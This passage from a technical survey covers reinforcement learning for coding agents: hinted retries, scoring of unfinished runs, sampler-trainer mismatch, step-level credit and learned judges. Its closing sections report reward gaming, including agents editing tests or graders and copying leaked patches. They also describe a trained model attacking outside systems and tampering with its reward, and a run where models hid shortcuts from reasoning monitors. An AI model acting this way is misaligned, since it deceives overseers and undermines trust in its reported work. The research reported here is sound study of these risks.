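Another option is to help the agent succeed. Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, gave hints to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct after it failed. The procedure had four parts:

1. The model attempted each of 817 tasks several times, and tests scored the patches.
2. For failed attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the issue, the reference patch and the error output. It wrote a short plan, an explanation of the error and a pointer to the right place in the code.
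3. The model tried again with these hints, under instructions to explain its reasoning as if it had not seen them.
4. Each passing run was paired with a failing, unhinted run of the same task, and training raised the probability of the passing run relative to the failing one.

The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. Most of this gain did not depend on the hints. The same training without hinted runs reached 19.8%, and imitating passing runs reached 20.8%, so the hints account for at most 13 more solved tasks out of 500. During data collection, the hints raised the success rate only from 16.9% to 20.3%.

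Da and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs, which included runs by Claude, so their experiment does not test hints in GRPO. Their harness also followed a fixed sequence of finding the code and then repairing it. Directly imitating hinted runs lowered the score from 20.8% to 16.8%, probably because the model came to rely on the hints.

### The Nebius study, step by step

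Golubev and colleagues, most of them at the company Nebius, describe a complete training procedure. It began with the 7,249 filtered tasks from SWE-rebench:

1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct attempted every task ten times, with a worked example in its prompt. Of roughly 72,000 runs, 6,548 passed.
2. The model imitated these runs once. Turns that had caused formatting errors stayed in the history but did not count towards the loss.
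3. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, each iteration sampled ten runs of each of 300 tasks. A run could last 40 turns and fill 65,000 tokens of context, the text that the model can take into account. The trainer scored the runs, dropped those with zero advantage and updated all the model's weights with DAPO.
4. In the second stage, the limits rose to 80 turns and 131,000 tokens. The difficulty filter left 2,028 tasks, and each iteration used 100 of them. The team also doubled the batch size and lowered DAPO's upper limit on the ratio from 1.3 to 1.26.

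The reward was 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, minus a penalty for runs of ten steps or more:

penalty = (steps − 10) / (maximum turns − 10)

In the first stage, the eleven-command date parser run would lose 0.03 points, a 25-step run 0.5 and a 40-step run a full point. A pass on the last permitted turn therefore scored 0, the same as a failure in under ten steps. As written, the formula also lets the trainer compare runs when all of them fail, but it then rewards failing quickly. Removing tasks that the agent had never solved, as the second stage did, limits this effect.

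| Model | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitation | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The last two columns show pass@1 on newer tasks that were not in the training set. The first stage produced most of the gain from reinforcement learning, and that gain also appeared on these tasks. The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on the newer tasks, where the standard errors are between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Some of the 3.3 points may come from a higher token limit in the evaluation, which was 131,000 for the final model and 65,000 for the previous one.

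After imitation, the agent solved 43.0% of the benchmark within ten attempts (pass@10), and after reinforcement learning it solved 58.4%. This rise doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning only improves the odds on tasks that a model could already solve, because Yue and colleagues found that the original models caught up with the reinforcement-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

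The training was synchronous, so each iteration waited for its slowest run to finish before updating the model. It used 16 machines with eight H200 GPUs each. Golubev and colleagues also note that, as a side effect, pass-or-fail rewards teach the agent to submit a patch even when it is unlikely to work, since giving up earns no reward.

### What to do with runs that hit a limit

Some runs end because the agent has used up its turns, time or context. Together AI masked all such runs when training DeepSWE-Preview, so they had no effect on the update. It argued that an agent can stumble on a correct patch without knowing it. For example, the agent might fix the bug in ten steps and then edit unrelated files until it runs out of turns. If the tests still pass, training rewards those edits too. In a comparison on Qwen3-14B, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

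Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding unfinished runs. Many of their longest runs came from agents stuck in a loop, and discarding those runs removes the examples that would teach the agent to stop looping. They do not report an experiment on this, but the way runs are scored supports their concern. If a submitted failure lowers the agent's score and an unfinished run has no effect, an agent that is likely to fail does better by never finishing.

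Early in *SWE-Master*'s training, about 20% of runs hit a limit, and 24.3% of those had already fixed the issue. In those runs, the agent kept writing and revising its own tests instead of submitting. Giving zero reward to runs that hit a limit made the average reward fall, and training eventually collapsed. *SWE-Master* therefore tests whatever code exists when the run stops and gives half the normal reward if it passes. It also tells the agent after each turn how many turns remain.

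*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, masks a response at the length limit only if the response is not incorrect and does not repeat itself. Looping failures therefore still count against the model. This was more stable and led to better final performance than masking all responses at the limit or none of them. Masking all of them produced fast early gains, followed by a decline.

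The table compares these rules on eight runs, using scores minus the group average. Masked runs are left out of the average.

| Runs | Zero without a submission | Mask every run at a limit | Half reward at a limit | Selective mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 submitted, correct | +0.75 | +0.60 | +0.69 | +0.71 |
| 3 submitted, wrong | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.29 |
| 1 at a limit, correct code | −0.25 | 0 | +0.19 | 0 |
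| 2 at a limit, looping on wrong code | −0.25 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.29 |

Nebius and Together AI are partly disagreeing about different runs. Together AI worries about runs that pass by accident, while Golubev and colleagues at Nebius worry about runs that loop and fail. The Nebius step penalty addresses both, because a run that reaches the last permitted turn scores 0 if it passes and −1 if it fails.

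Work on imitation learning supports Together AI's concern. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that training on even passing runs can severely degrade a model if the runs contain loops, typically an agent reading the same files repeatedly. The paper removes runs that repeat an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row.

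Nobody has compared all these rules on one model and one set of tasks, and the results so far are mixed. Mehta and colleagues excluded runs that hit a length limit, yet their agent's runs became shorter. *SWE-Master* penalised such runs, and its agent came to use more turns while its score rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. A developer can at least read a sample of the unfinished runs before choosing a rule, since excluding them all is risky if most are stuck in loops, and scoring them all as zero is risky if many contain working code.

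### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The ratio ρ is valid only if the tokens were sampled from π_old. Midway through the Nebius training, an upgrade to vLLM, the program that generated the runs, switched on two filters that exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten iterations. They recovered once the team switched the filters off.

Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and a filter keeps only the top two. The sampler rescales these to 0.625 and 0.375. The trainer still uses 0.5 as the probability of drawing the first token, which understates how often the sampler picks it. If the trainer used the true sampling probability, the ratio would start at 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 before any update, already at the usual lower limit.

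Golubev and colleagues turn off all such filters during training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps them because they prevent training on very improbable tokens. It records which tokens the filter allowed at each point and applies the same restriction to the model being trained. In the example, both probabilities are then 0.625, so the ratio starts at 1.

Even without filters, the same weights can give slightly different probabilities during generation and training. Most systems generate runs with one program and calculate updates with another, and the two programs add numbers in different orders. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result.

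*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch matters by building a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. On mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary vLLM began to deteriorate after 280 steps, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching generator and everything else unchanged, the reward reached 0.753.

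The two programs' probabilities differed little on average, but for a few tokens one was almost three times the other. In another test, on a much smaller model, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction during the first ten steps, falling after a good result or rising after a bad one. No tokens did so with the matching generator. The study did not cover coding agents, which have longer runs and so more opportunities for such errors.

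Making the generator and trainer use the same arithmetic slows generation, so most developers correct for the difference instead. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios. A generator might give a token a probability of 0.08, while the trainer gives it 0.10 with the same weights and an update raises that to 0.11. The mismatch ratio is then 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25, and the update ratio is 0.11 / 0.10 = 1.1. Clipping limits only the update ratio. Truncated importance sampling, which Mehta and colleagues use, multiplies each token's contribution by a capped ratio that corrects for the mismatch. *MintAct* sets the cap at 2 so that no single token can dominate the update.

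*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, rather than being a fixed rounding problem. It proposes lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, when the average response suddenly gets longer. In its experiments, this worked better than importance sampling. The two explanations are compatible, since rounding can start the mismatch and large updates can amplify it.

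A run's tokens can also change before they reach the trainer. If a system stores the run as text and later splits it into tokens again, the new tokens may differ from those the model chose. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training a model on more than 10,000 software engineering environments and avoiding this mismatch by passing the original tokens directly to the trainer.

### Learning from an older model's runs

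Synchronous training keeps the runs up to date but leaves many GPUs idle while the slowest runs finish. *PEARL* (2026) reports that generating runs for an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs as the updates had. Many developers, including Reflection, therefore use asynchronous training, in which generation and updates happen at the same time. Chen and colleagues report that their asynchronous system is two to four times as fast as existing ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding model of the software company Cursor, also describes highly asynchronous training.

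The drawback is that the trainer learns from runs by older versions of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this lag into what builds up while a run is being generated and what builds up while the finished run waits to be used. If a run starts with version 100, finishes when the trainer has reached version 103 and enters an update at version 105, three versions of lag come from generation and two from waiting. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, allowing more lag slowed early learning.

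Too much lag can also make training collapse. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result on this effect. At both model sizes the agent tried, training collapsed once the lag passed a threshold, but remained stable with a correction based on importance sampling.

Discarding every old run would waste the longest ones, which take the most compute. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that keeps a long run if enough of it is recent, and masks only the tokens that are too old. Short runs finish first, so at the start of training the model could wrongly learn to associate length with success. To guard against this, the system generates several times as many runs as it needs before the first update, so that long ones have time to finish.

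*DeepSeek-V3.2* masks only failing runs, and only when the current model has moved too far from the one that produced them. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes but can be misled by mistakes it would no longer make.

Groups make the problem harder because a group is complete only when its slowest run has finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses one run per task. This also suits settings where a task can't be repeated, such as learning from live users. But a single run has no group average to use as a baseline, so the baseline has to come from elsewhere, such as the critic that GRPO removed. *Li²SAO* (October 2026) combines a critic with group comparisons and applies the method to software engineering runs of up to 300 turns, in which the model's weights can change between commands.

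## Adding feedback on steps without defining a correct step

Because GRPO gives every command in a run the same advantage, it rewards wasted commands in a passing run and penalises useful ones in a failing run. Developers can provide finer feedback without defining a correct step. They can compare a step with an alternative, measure progress towards passing the tests, or have a model judge how the agent worked.

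### Replaying a step from a saved state

A trainer can save a repository in the middle of a run, restore it later and try something else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use this to score individual steps. For each finished run, their method works as follows:

1. Choose up to four steps at which the model was unsure what to do, favouring edits and shell commands over reading files.
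2. Restore the environment to the moment before each chosen step.
3. Have the model take a different action there and carry on to the end.
4. Test the result.

The advantage of a chosen step t is the difference between the two final rewards:

A_t = R(τ) − R(τ′_t)

Here τ is the original run and τ′_t is the replay from step t. All other steps keep the usual advantage, the run's reward minus the group's average. The replay is used only to score the original run, not as training data.

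A chosen step therefore gets +1 if the original run passed and the replay failed, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both had the same result. A detour in a passing run gets no credit if the agent also passes without it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent edited the right code but put a typo in an error message, and a test failed. A replay with a slightly different edit passed, so the original edit got −1. A step can get −1 even when all eight runs in a group fail.

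On average, A_t is the step's value, Q^π, minus the average value of the alternatives. The weaker agent in the date parser example passes 60% of the time after writing script A and 30% after script B. If the original run used A and the replay uses B, A_t averages 0.3. A single comparison is much noisier. It gives +1 in 42% of cases, 0 in 46%, and −1, which penalises the better script, in 12%.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 3,472 tasks. With 24,000 original runs, replay reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while GRPO with only test results reached 36.4%. Replay also increased the compute used from 188 to 321 H100-hours. For a fairer comparison, they continued GRPO training on the same eight GPUs until it had also run for 40 hours. GRPO completed 37,824 runs in that time but reached only 36.7%, so better credit assignment helped more here than extra runs.

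The replays might have helped simply by finding more correct patches. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model with ordinary GRPO, but replaced the original run with a replay whenever the replay scored higher. On a smaller budget, this model reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO alone and 36.2% for scoring steps by replay.

The benefit depends on keeping the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying low. When Li and colleagues doubled this overhead on the smaller budget, the score fell to 34.8%. At four times the overhead, it was 33.2%, slightly below GRPO's 33.4% in that comparison. Each figure comes from one training run.

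Restoration must also be exact, because a test that fails at random can make a harmless step appear to cause the failure. Li and colleagues ran each reference patch three times and removed the 7% to 9% of tasks whose results varied. They also froze package versions and replayed recorded network responses.

### Rewarding progress

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to compare steps from different runs that reach the same state, but runs on a real repository rarely do so. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of this kind and had to treat states as equal if the same numbers of tests passed and the agent had found and read the same relevant files. The methods scored 58.4% and 59.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for GRPO. The paper's own method, also called SWE-MILE, instead rewards each step for the progress it makes.

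The danger with progress rewards is that an agent may collect them instead of finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and rewards each step for the change in potential. Without discounting of later rewards, the intermediate terms cancel over a run of T steps:

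[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every run of a task starts in the same state. If the potential is zero when a run ends, the extra rewards sum to −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does. They therefore change every policy's expected score by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

For example, let the potential be the share of the date parser's four new tests that pass:

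| Run | Progress rewards, in order | Their sum | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow edit, submit | +0.75, −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow edit, undo it, narrow edit again, submit | +0.75, −0.75, +0.75, −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow edit, wider edit, submit | +0.75, +0.25, −1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent gains nothing by repeating an edit or stopping halfway.

This is a problem for GRPO, which compares the total scores of whole runs. If the progress rewards add the same amount to every run, they cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. They can help only if the trainer credits them to individual steps. SWE-MILE does this, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to its method.

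SWE-MILE measures progress in finding files and in passing tests. A relevant file, usually one that the reference patch changes, counts 0.2 once its name appears in a search result and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. Φ_files is the average over these files. Progress on the tests is:

Φ_tests = (share of new tests that pass) − 0.1 × (1 if any old test broke, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of old tests that broke)

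The total potential is 0.05 × Φ_files + 0.2 × Φ_tests. Each step gets the change it causes, plus a share of later changes, because a good edit often depends on an earlier search. A change k steps later contributes 0.2 × 0.9^k of its value. In the eleven-command date parser run, the credits are:

| Command | Own change | Share of later changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the function | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
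| 2. Open the file | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.068 |
| 3. Write the script | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 4. Run it and see the crash | 0 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 5. Make the narrow edit | 0.150 | 0.008 | 0.158 |
| 6. Run the script and see the second crash | 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 7. Make the wider edit | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 8–11. Run the script and tests, delete the script, submit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The narrow edit gets the most credit, although it would have failed as a final patch. Command 6, which showed the agent that this edit was inadequate, gets only 0.009. SWE-MILE locates the steps where test results changed, which may not be the steps where the agent learned what to do.

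The trainer adds these credits to the outcome advantage, which is the run's reward minus the average reward of the other runs. If two of eight runs pass, a passing run has an outcome advantage of +0.86, so the test result still outweighs the credits. But the potential does not return to zero at the end, so a failed run keeps some credit for its progress.

Scoring progress requires test results after every edit. SWE-MILE copies each edit to a second container and runs the hidden tests there while the agent continues. In one training run, this took about 7 seconds per edit but delayed the average attempt by only 2 seconds, because the model was usually still writing. On tasks that required a whole repository, each check took about five minutes, and Cui and colleagues used four extra containers per attempt.

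The test results also show how long an agent kept working after it had fixed the issue. If a run reaches its limit with working code, its reward is the fraction of its turns that the agent had used when the tests first passed. An agent that fixed the issue on turn 50 of 200 gets a reward of 0.25.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.6% to 63.8% with SWE-MILE and to 58.2% with GRPO. The model averaged 82 turns after SWE-MILE training and 114 after GRPO. SWE-MILE's score fell to 60.7% without credit for test progress and to 62.0% without credit for finding files. For every method, Cui and colleagues report the best of several saved models, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

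SWE-MILE also discards groups in which all runs pass or all fail, so it does not use partial progress on the hardest tasks. Because it rewards the agent for opening files that the reference patch changes, it gives less reward to a correct fix made in other files.

### Grading how the agent worked

Test results and lists of files do not show whether an agent investigated carefully. Han and colleagues have a language model write a rubric for each issue. It lists the files and functions that should matter, the kind of change to expect and a reasonable number of steps. It also covers whether the agent searched, edited and tested in a sensible order. A second model, trained on pairs of better and worse runs, gives the finished run a score between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues call this second model a process reward model, although it scores whole runs rather than individual steps.

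They combine this score with the test result:

R = (1 − m) × s if the tests fail
R = m + (1 − m) × s if they pass

The constant m lies between 0.5 and 1. If m is 0.7, failing runs score between 0 and 0.3 and passing runs between 0.7 and 1, so every passing run scores higher than every failing one.

Adding the rubric to training on tests raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 36.2% to 38.9%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 61.1% to 63.5%. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. Two other groups tried the method on different models and found similar gains over GRPO, of 2.7 points (Li and colleagues) and 2.3 points (Cui and colleagues). These similar results are good evidence of a real but modest benefit.

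A rubric can still imply that there is only one correct route. If it names the files the agent should change, a valid fix in another file may get a lower score.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses the model being trained as the judge. In its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the model compares pairs of its own runs that have the same task and the same test result, so it never decides whether a patch is correct. For two failing runs, it judges which agent came closer to the bug, gathered more useful evidence and made more sensible edits. Its input includes the reference patch, the commands and their outputs, but not the agent's reasoning.

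For each pair of runs, the model picks the better one and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. Eight failing runs require 20 comparisons. A statistical model turns the results into a ranking, sets scores near the average to zero and scales the rest to between −0.15 and +0.15. In the main experiments, all passing runs kept a reward of 1, because ranking only the failing runs worked at least as well as ranking both groups.

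After 400 updates, Qwen3-14B scored 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified with this method and 32.1% with test results alone. For Qwen3-32B, the gain after 270 updates was only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between evaluations. Random rewards of the same size did not help Qwen3-14B, so the comparisons between runs must have carried useful information. The comparisons lengthened training by 20%, but Qwen3-14B did better after 270 updates with them than after 400 without them. In preliminary tests, scoring each run separately against a fixed rubric gave no clear improvement, perhaps because comparing two runs is easier for an untrained judge than grading one.

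The two methods give their judges very different influence when every run in a group fails. Suppose m is 0.7, and four of eight failing runs have a rubric score of 0.6 while the other four have 0.4. Their rewards are 0.18 and 0.12. Han and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, which is 0.03, so the advantages become +1 and −1, as if four of the runs had passed. Behavioral Self-Rewarding does not divide by the standard deviation, so no run in such a group can have an advantage above 0.17.

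### Judging runs without running tests

A model can also learn to predict from the record of a run whether its patch passes. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a 30-billion-parameter judge on up to 100,000 runs that tests had already labelled. It reads the whole run and answers yes or no, and its score is:

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The judge must be able to read long records. It could score only 12.5% of runs with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but 99.5% with a limit of 128,000.

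Shum and colleagues trained an agent on the judge's score, plus 1 if the tests passed and minus 0.5 if the run did not finish. The agent reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. An agent trained on the judge's score alone improved quickly at first but then fell behind. But on four other benchmarks, it did about as well as the agent trained on tests.

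A judge that selects good patches can still be a bad reward. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally good at choosing among 32 finished attempts, improving the result by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was stable with one judge but collapsed with the other. Selection only requires the best attempt to score highest, whereas training uses the score of every attempt. The judge that led to the collapse was worse at separating passing from failing runs. It was also about three times worse calibrated, so its scores were further from the true pass rates. The experiment doesn't show which of these flaws caused the collapse.

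Even the final judge scores a random failing run higher than a random passing run 22% to 25% of the time, depending on the agent.

*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) measured the errors of a similar judge, which writes an explanation before its verdict, on 43,445 runs. The judge agreed with the tests on 78% of runs, but two thirds of the runs had passed, so a judge that approved everything would have reached 66%. It recognised 85% of the passing runs but only 64% of the failing ones. On the tasks from R2E-Gym, its accuracy was 62%, below the 68% that approving everything would have achieved. Before training, the same model recognised 51 of 14,704 failing runs.

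Hu and Chong have not yet used the judge as a reward. If a developer rewarded every run the judge approved, about 30% of the rewarded runs would be wrong when the agent solves half its tasks, and about 79% when it solves a tenth of them. With the error rates that Datacurve found for SWE-Bench Pro's tests, the figures were 10% and 50%. The judge could also do worse with other agents, because all the runs came from one model in one harness.

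### Step rewards behind a gate

The simplest step rewards depend only on the form of a command. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the agent 0.1 points for each well-formed command, along with a reward for how it called its tools. The final patch earned 10 points if it passed the tests, 0 if it failed them and −1 if it was empty. The agent received −2 if it never submitted.

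When Sun and colleagues simply added these rewards together, training collapsed. The share of SWE-bench Verified runs in which the agent submitted fell from 47.6% to 1.4% after 100 updates. They attribute this to reward gaming, which could happen because an agent can earn more by never submitting. Counting only the reward for form, an agent that issues 40 well-formed commands without submitting earns 4 − 2 = 2 points, while one that submits a failing patch after ten commands earns 1 point. Unlike changes in potential, these rewards do not cancel, so the agent can keep collecting them.

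Their remedy, Gated Reward Accumulation (G-RA), counts the step rewards only if the agent submits a non-empty patch. The first agent then gets −2 and the second still gets 1. With the gate, the share of runs that ended in a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 updates, then fell to 80.6% after 100.

The agent solved 0.2% of the tasks, or one in 500, both before and after training. The share of runs that changed any code first rose from 19.6% to 23.8%, then fell to 17.2%. Even with the gate, an agent has a reason to pad a run, since submitting a failing patch after 40 commands brings a higher reward than submitting one after ten. Cui and colleagues also tried G-RA on a much stronger model, where it scored 57.9%, slightly below GRPO's 58.2%.

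### What each method assumes

| Method | What it treats as good | What it needs | Role of the test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | A step that leads to a better result than an alternative | Cheap, exact restoration | Only source of reward |
| SWE-MILE | A step that reveals a relevant file or improves test results | A list of relevant files and a result for each test | Usually outweighs step credit |
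| SWE-TRACE (Han and colleagues) | A run that fits a rubric | A rubric writer and a trained judge | Puts every pass above every failure |
| Behavioral Self-Rewarding | A run that the model prefers to another with the same result | The reference patch | Puts every pass above every failure |
| SWE-RM with tests | A run that resembles passing runs | Many labelled runs | Puts passes above failures, sometimes barely |
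| SWE-RM alone | A run that resembles passing runs | Many labelled runs | Used only to train the judge |
| G-RA | A well-formed command | Rules about form | Outweighs step rewards unless a run is very long |

Only Counterfactual Rollout Replay, SWE-MILE and G-RA score individual steps. The others rank whole runs, which helps when the test results are tied, but a pointless command in a highly rated run still gets the same credit as the command that found the bug.

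Among the methods that use a judge, SWE-TRACE and Behavioral Self-Rewarding best keep the judge from overriding the tests, because their formulas guarantee a gap between passing and failing runs. In SWE-RM's combined reward, a failing run with a judge score of 0.95 gets 0.95 and a passing run with a score of 0.05 gets 1.05, so the judge can almost cancel the test result. SWE-MILE offers no formal guarantee for individual steps. If 15 of 16 runs pass, each passing run has an advantage of only 0.07, so a step that breaks several tests can end up with a negative advantage even though its run passes.

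Replay assumes the least about good debugging, since it only tests whether another action would have led to a different result. It also needs the most compute. Replay beat GRPO by 5.3 points and SWE-MILE beat it by 5.6 in separate experiments, but the models, tasks and harnesses differed, so the gains are not comparable. When Li and colleagues combined replay with SWE-TRACE's rubrics, the score rose from 41.7% to 44.9%.

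### Can an agent game a learned judge?

DeepSeek gave up learned step scores partly because a model can learn to get high scores from the judge without reasoning well. A coding agent could get them by appearing careful. For example, the judge in Behavioral Self-Rewarding receives the number of commands the agent ran after its last edit, as a sign that it checked its work. An agent could raise that number with checks that test nothing. A rubric that names the expected files could also reward an agent for opening them without using what they contain.

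One way to limit the judge's influence is to rank every passing run above every failing one, so that an agent can't make up for a wrong patch by looking diligent. But when every attempt in a group fails, the judge's scores alone determine which behaviour is reinforced. Keeping the judge's reward small, and not dividing rewards by their standard deviation, limits how much its errors affect training.

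Another reply is that the judge can improve along with the agent. In Behavioral Self-Rewarding they are the same model, so the agent has no fixed judge whose weaknesses it can learn. However, when the model judges, it may overlook the same mistakes it makes as an agent. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compared the model's verdicts with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was moderate, and late in training it declined somewhat while the agent's benchmark scores kept rising.

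Those scores are the best evidence that gaming has not cancelled the benefits so far. The judges did not score the benchmarks, and agents trained with better judges solved more tasks. The scores do not rule out gaming in longer training runs or with more capable agents.

Developers can also avoid learned judges by using replay or SWE-MILE, which get feedback from tests and the agent's actions. The agent then can't earn reward by pleasing a judge, but feedback on steps does not stop it from tampering with the tests. Li and colleagues found that agents changed test files or other parts of the grading setup, instead of fixing the code, on about 4.3% of tasks after ordinary GRPO and 3.9% after training with replay.

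## Checking that an agent that passes has done the work

An agent can pass every test without having done what the user wanted. It may have tampered with the grading, found a patch by chance after dozens of blind attempts, or written code that the project's maintainers would not accept. All of these runs earn the full reward, so a developer has to check for each problem separately.

### Ways to game a coding reward

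Reward gaming means raising the score without doing the task. Apart from tricks with timing, gaming in coding tasks mostly takes three forms:

- The agent fits its code to particular tests. If it could see that one test calls `parse_date` on three spaces, it might check for exactly three spaces, and the function would still crash on two.
- The agent alters the grader, for example by weakening an old test or changing the settings that decide which tests run.
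- The agent finds the answer in its environment, such as a leftover copy of the developer's patch, and submits it.

Extra tests can expose code that works only on known inputs, and comparing the test files before and after a run exposes tampering. A copied patch is harder to catch because it is correct, and only the record of the run shows where it came from.

Training on groups of runs can make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task eight times, fails seven times without cheating, and passes once by editing a test. GRPO gives the passing attempt an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.00 for a legitimate pass on a task that the agent solves half the time.

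### How often agents do it

Published rates of gaming differ by a factor of about a thousand, mainly because researchers have counted different things. The agents trained for *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* changed tests or other parts of the grading setup on about 4% of tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives much lower rates for one serious kind of gaming, in which the model tries to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records from the model's training and found that it tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

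Even at those low rates, a training run of 100 million attempts, the scale that Reflection reported, would include 50,000 tries and 10,000 successes.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* tested models on invented tasks where gaming the score required causing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini each gamed the score on more than half of these tasks. Every task offered an opportunity to cheat, so the result measures how often the models cheat when they can, not how often they would cheat on ordinary tasks. If a developer removes most of the opportunities, a model may rarely cheat even though it is still very likely to when it gets the chance.

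### When gaming spreads

A model that learns to edit tests may learn only that, or it may learn more generally to pursue a score. In 2024 Anthropic investigated how simple gaming could develop into tampering with the reward itself. In November 2025 it reported that models that learn to game coding rewards can also begin to misbehave in other ways.

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment at Anthropic. The researchers took a model of the same class as Claude Opus and trained it by reinforcement learning on 80 production environments that they knew it could game. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to game them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it then attacked systems outside the test to get an answer key, in one case after describing its target as real. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus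 was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give dangerous weapons advice when a grader seemed likely to reward it.

Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader, or no reward to gain from misbehaving. Qi, Wright and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. Its written reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader. The simplest reading is that it had learned to get a high score by any available means, and had not become hostile in general.

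That makes the problem hard to detect, because ordinary tests of a model's behaviour often contain nothing that looks like a grader. Qi, Wright and colleagues report that such tests barely reveal any problem in Hacker-Opus. A coding agent is probably more prone to the problem than a chatbot, because it usually has a test suite available while it works.

The experiment was deliberately a worst case in one respect, because all 80 environments were open to gaming. Anthropic considers it a plausible stand-in for a real training run by a developer that made little effort to prevent gaming. Comparison with the starting model shows that this training changed the behaviour, but that comparison alone can't separate the effect of gaming from the effect of so much further reinforcement learning. Qi, Wright and colleagues tentatively conclude that gaming in training is a plausible contributor to recent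 incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems.

The fine-tuning study offers some independent support. Training on tasks where gaming did minor harm raised the rate of successful gaming on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate on tasks where gaming required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But the training and test tasks had similar structures, which may explain some of the increase.

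### Google's accidental experiment

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the easiest ways to catch gaming, because models often describe their shortcuts before taking them. Developers may then be tempted to penalise these descriptions. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses what happened, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

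Over the course of training, terms related to gaming appeared 61% less often in what the model wrote, but signs of gaming in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Monitoring only the model's wording would therefore have given the false impression that the problem was going away.

These figures can be put on one scale. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs reflects an equal rise in gaming:

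| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, silent gaming quadrupled while openly discussed gaming fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% fall must then have come from something other than less openly discussed gaming, such as shorter mentions of it.

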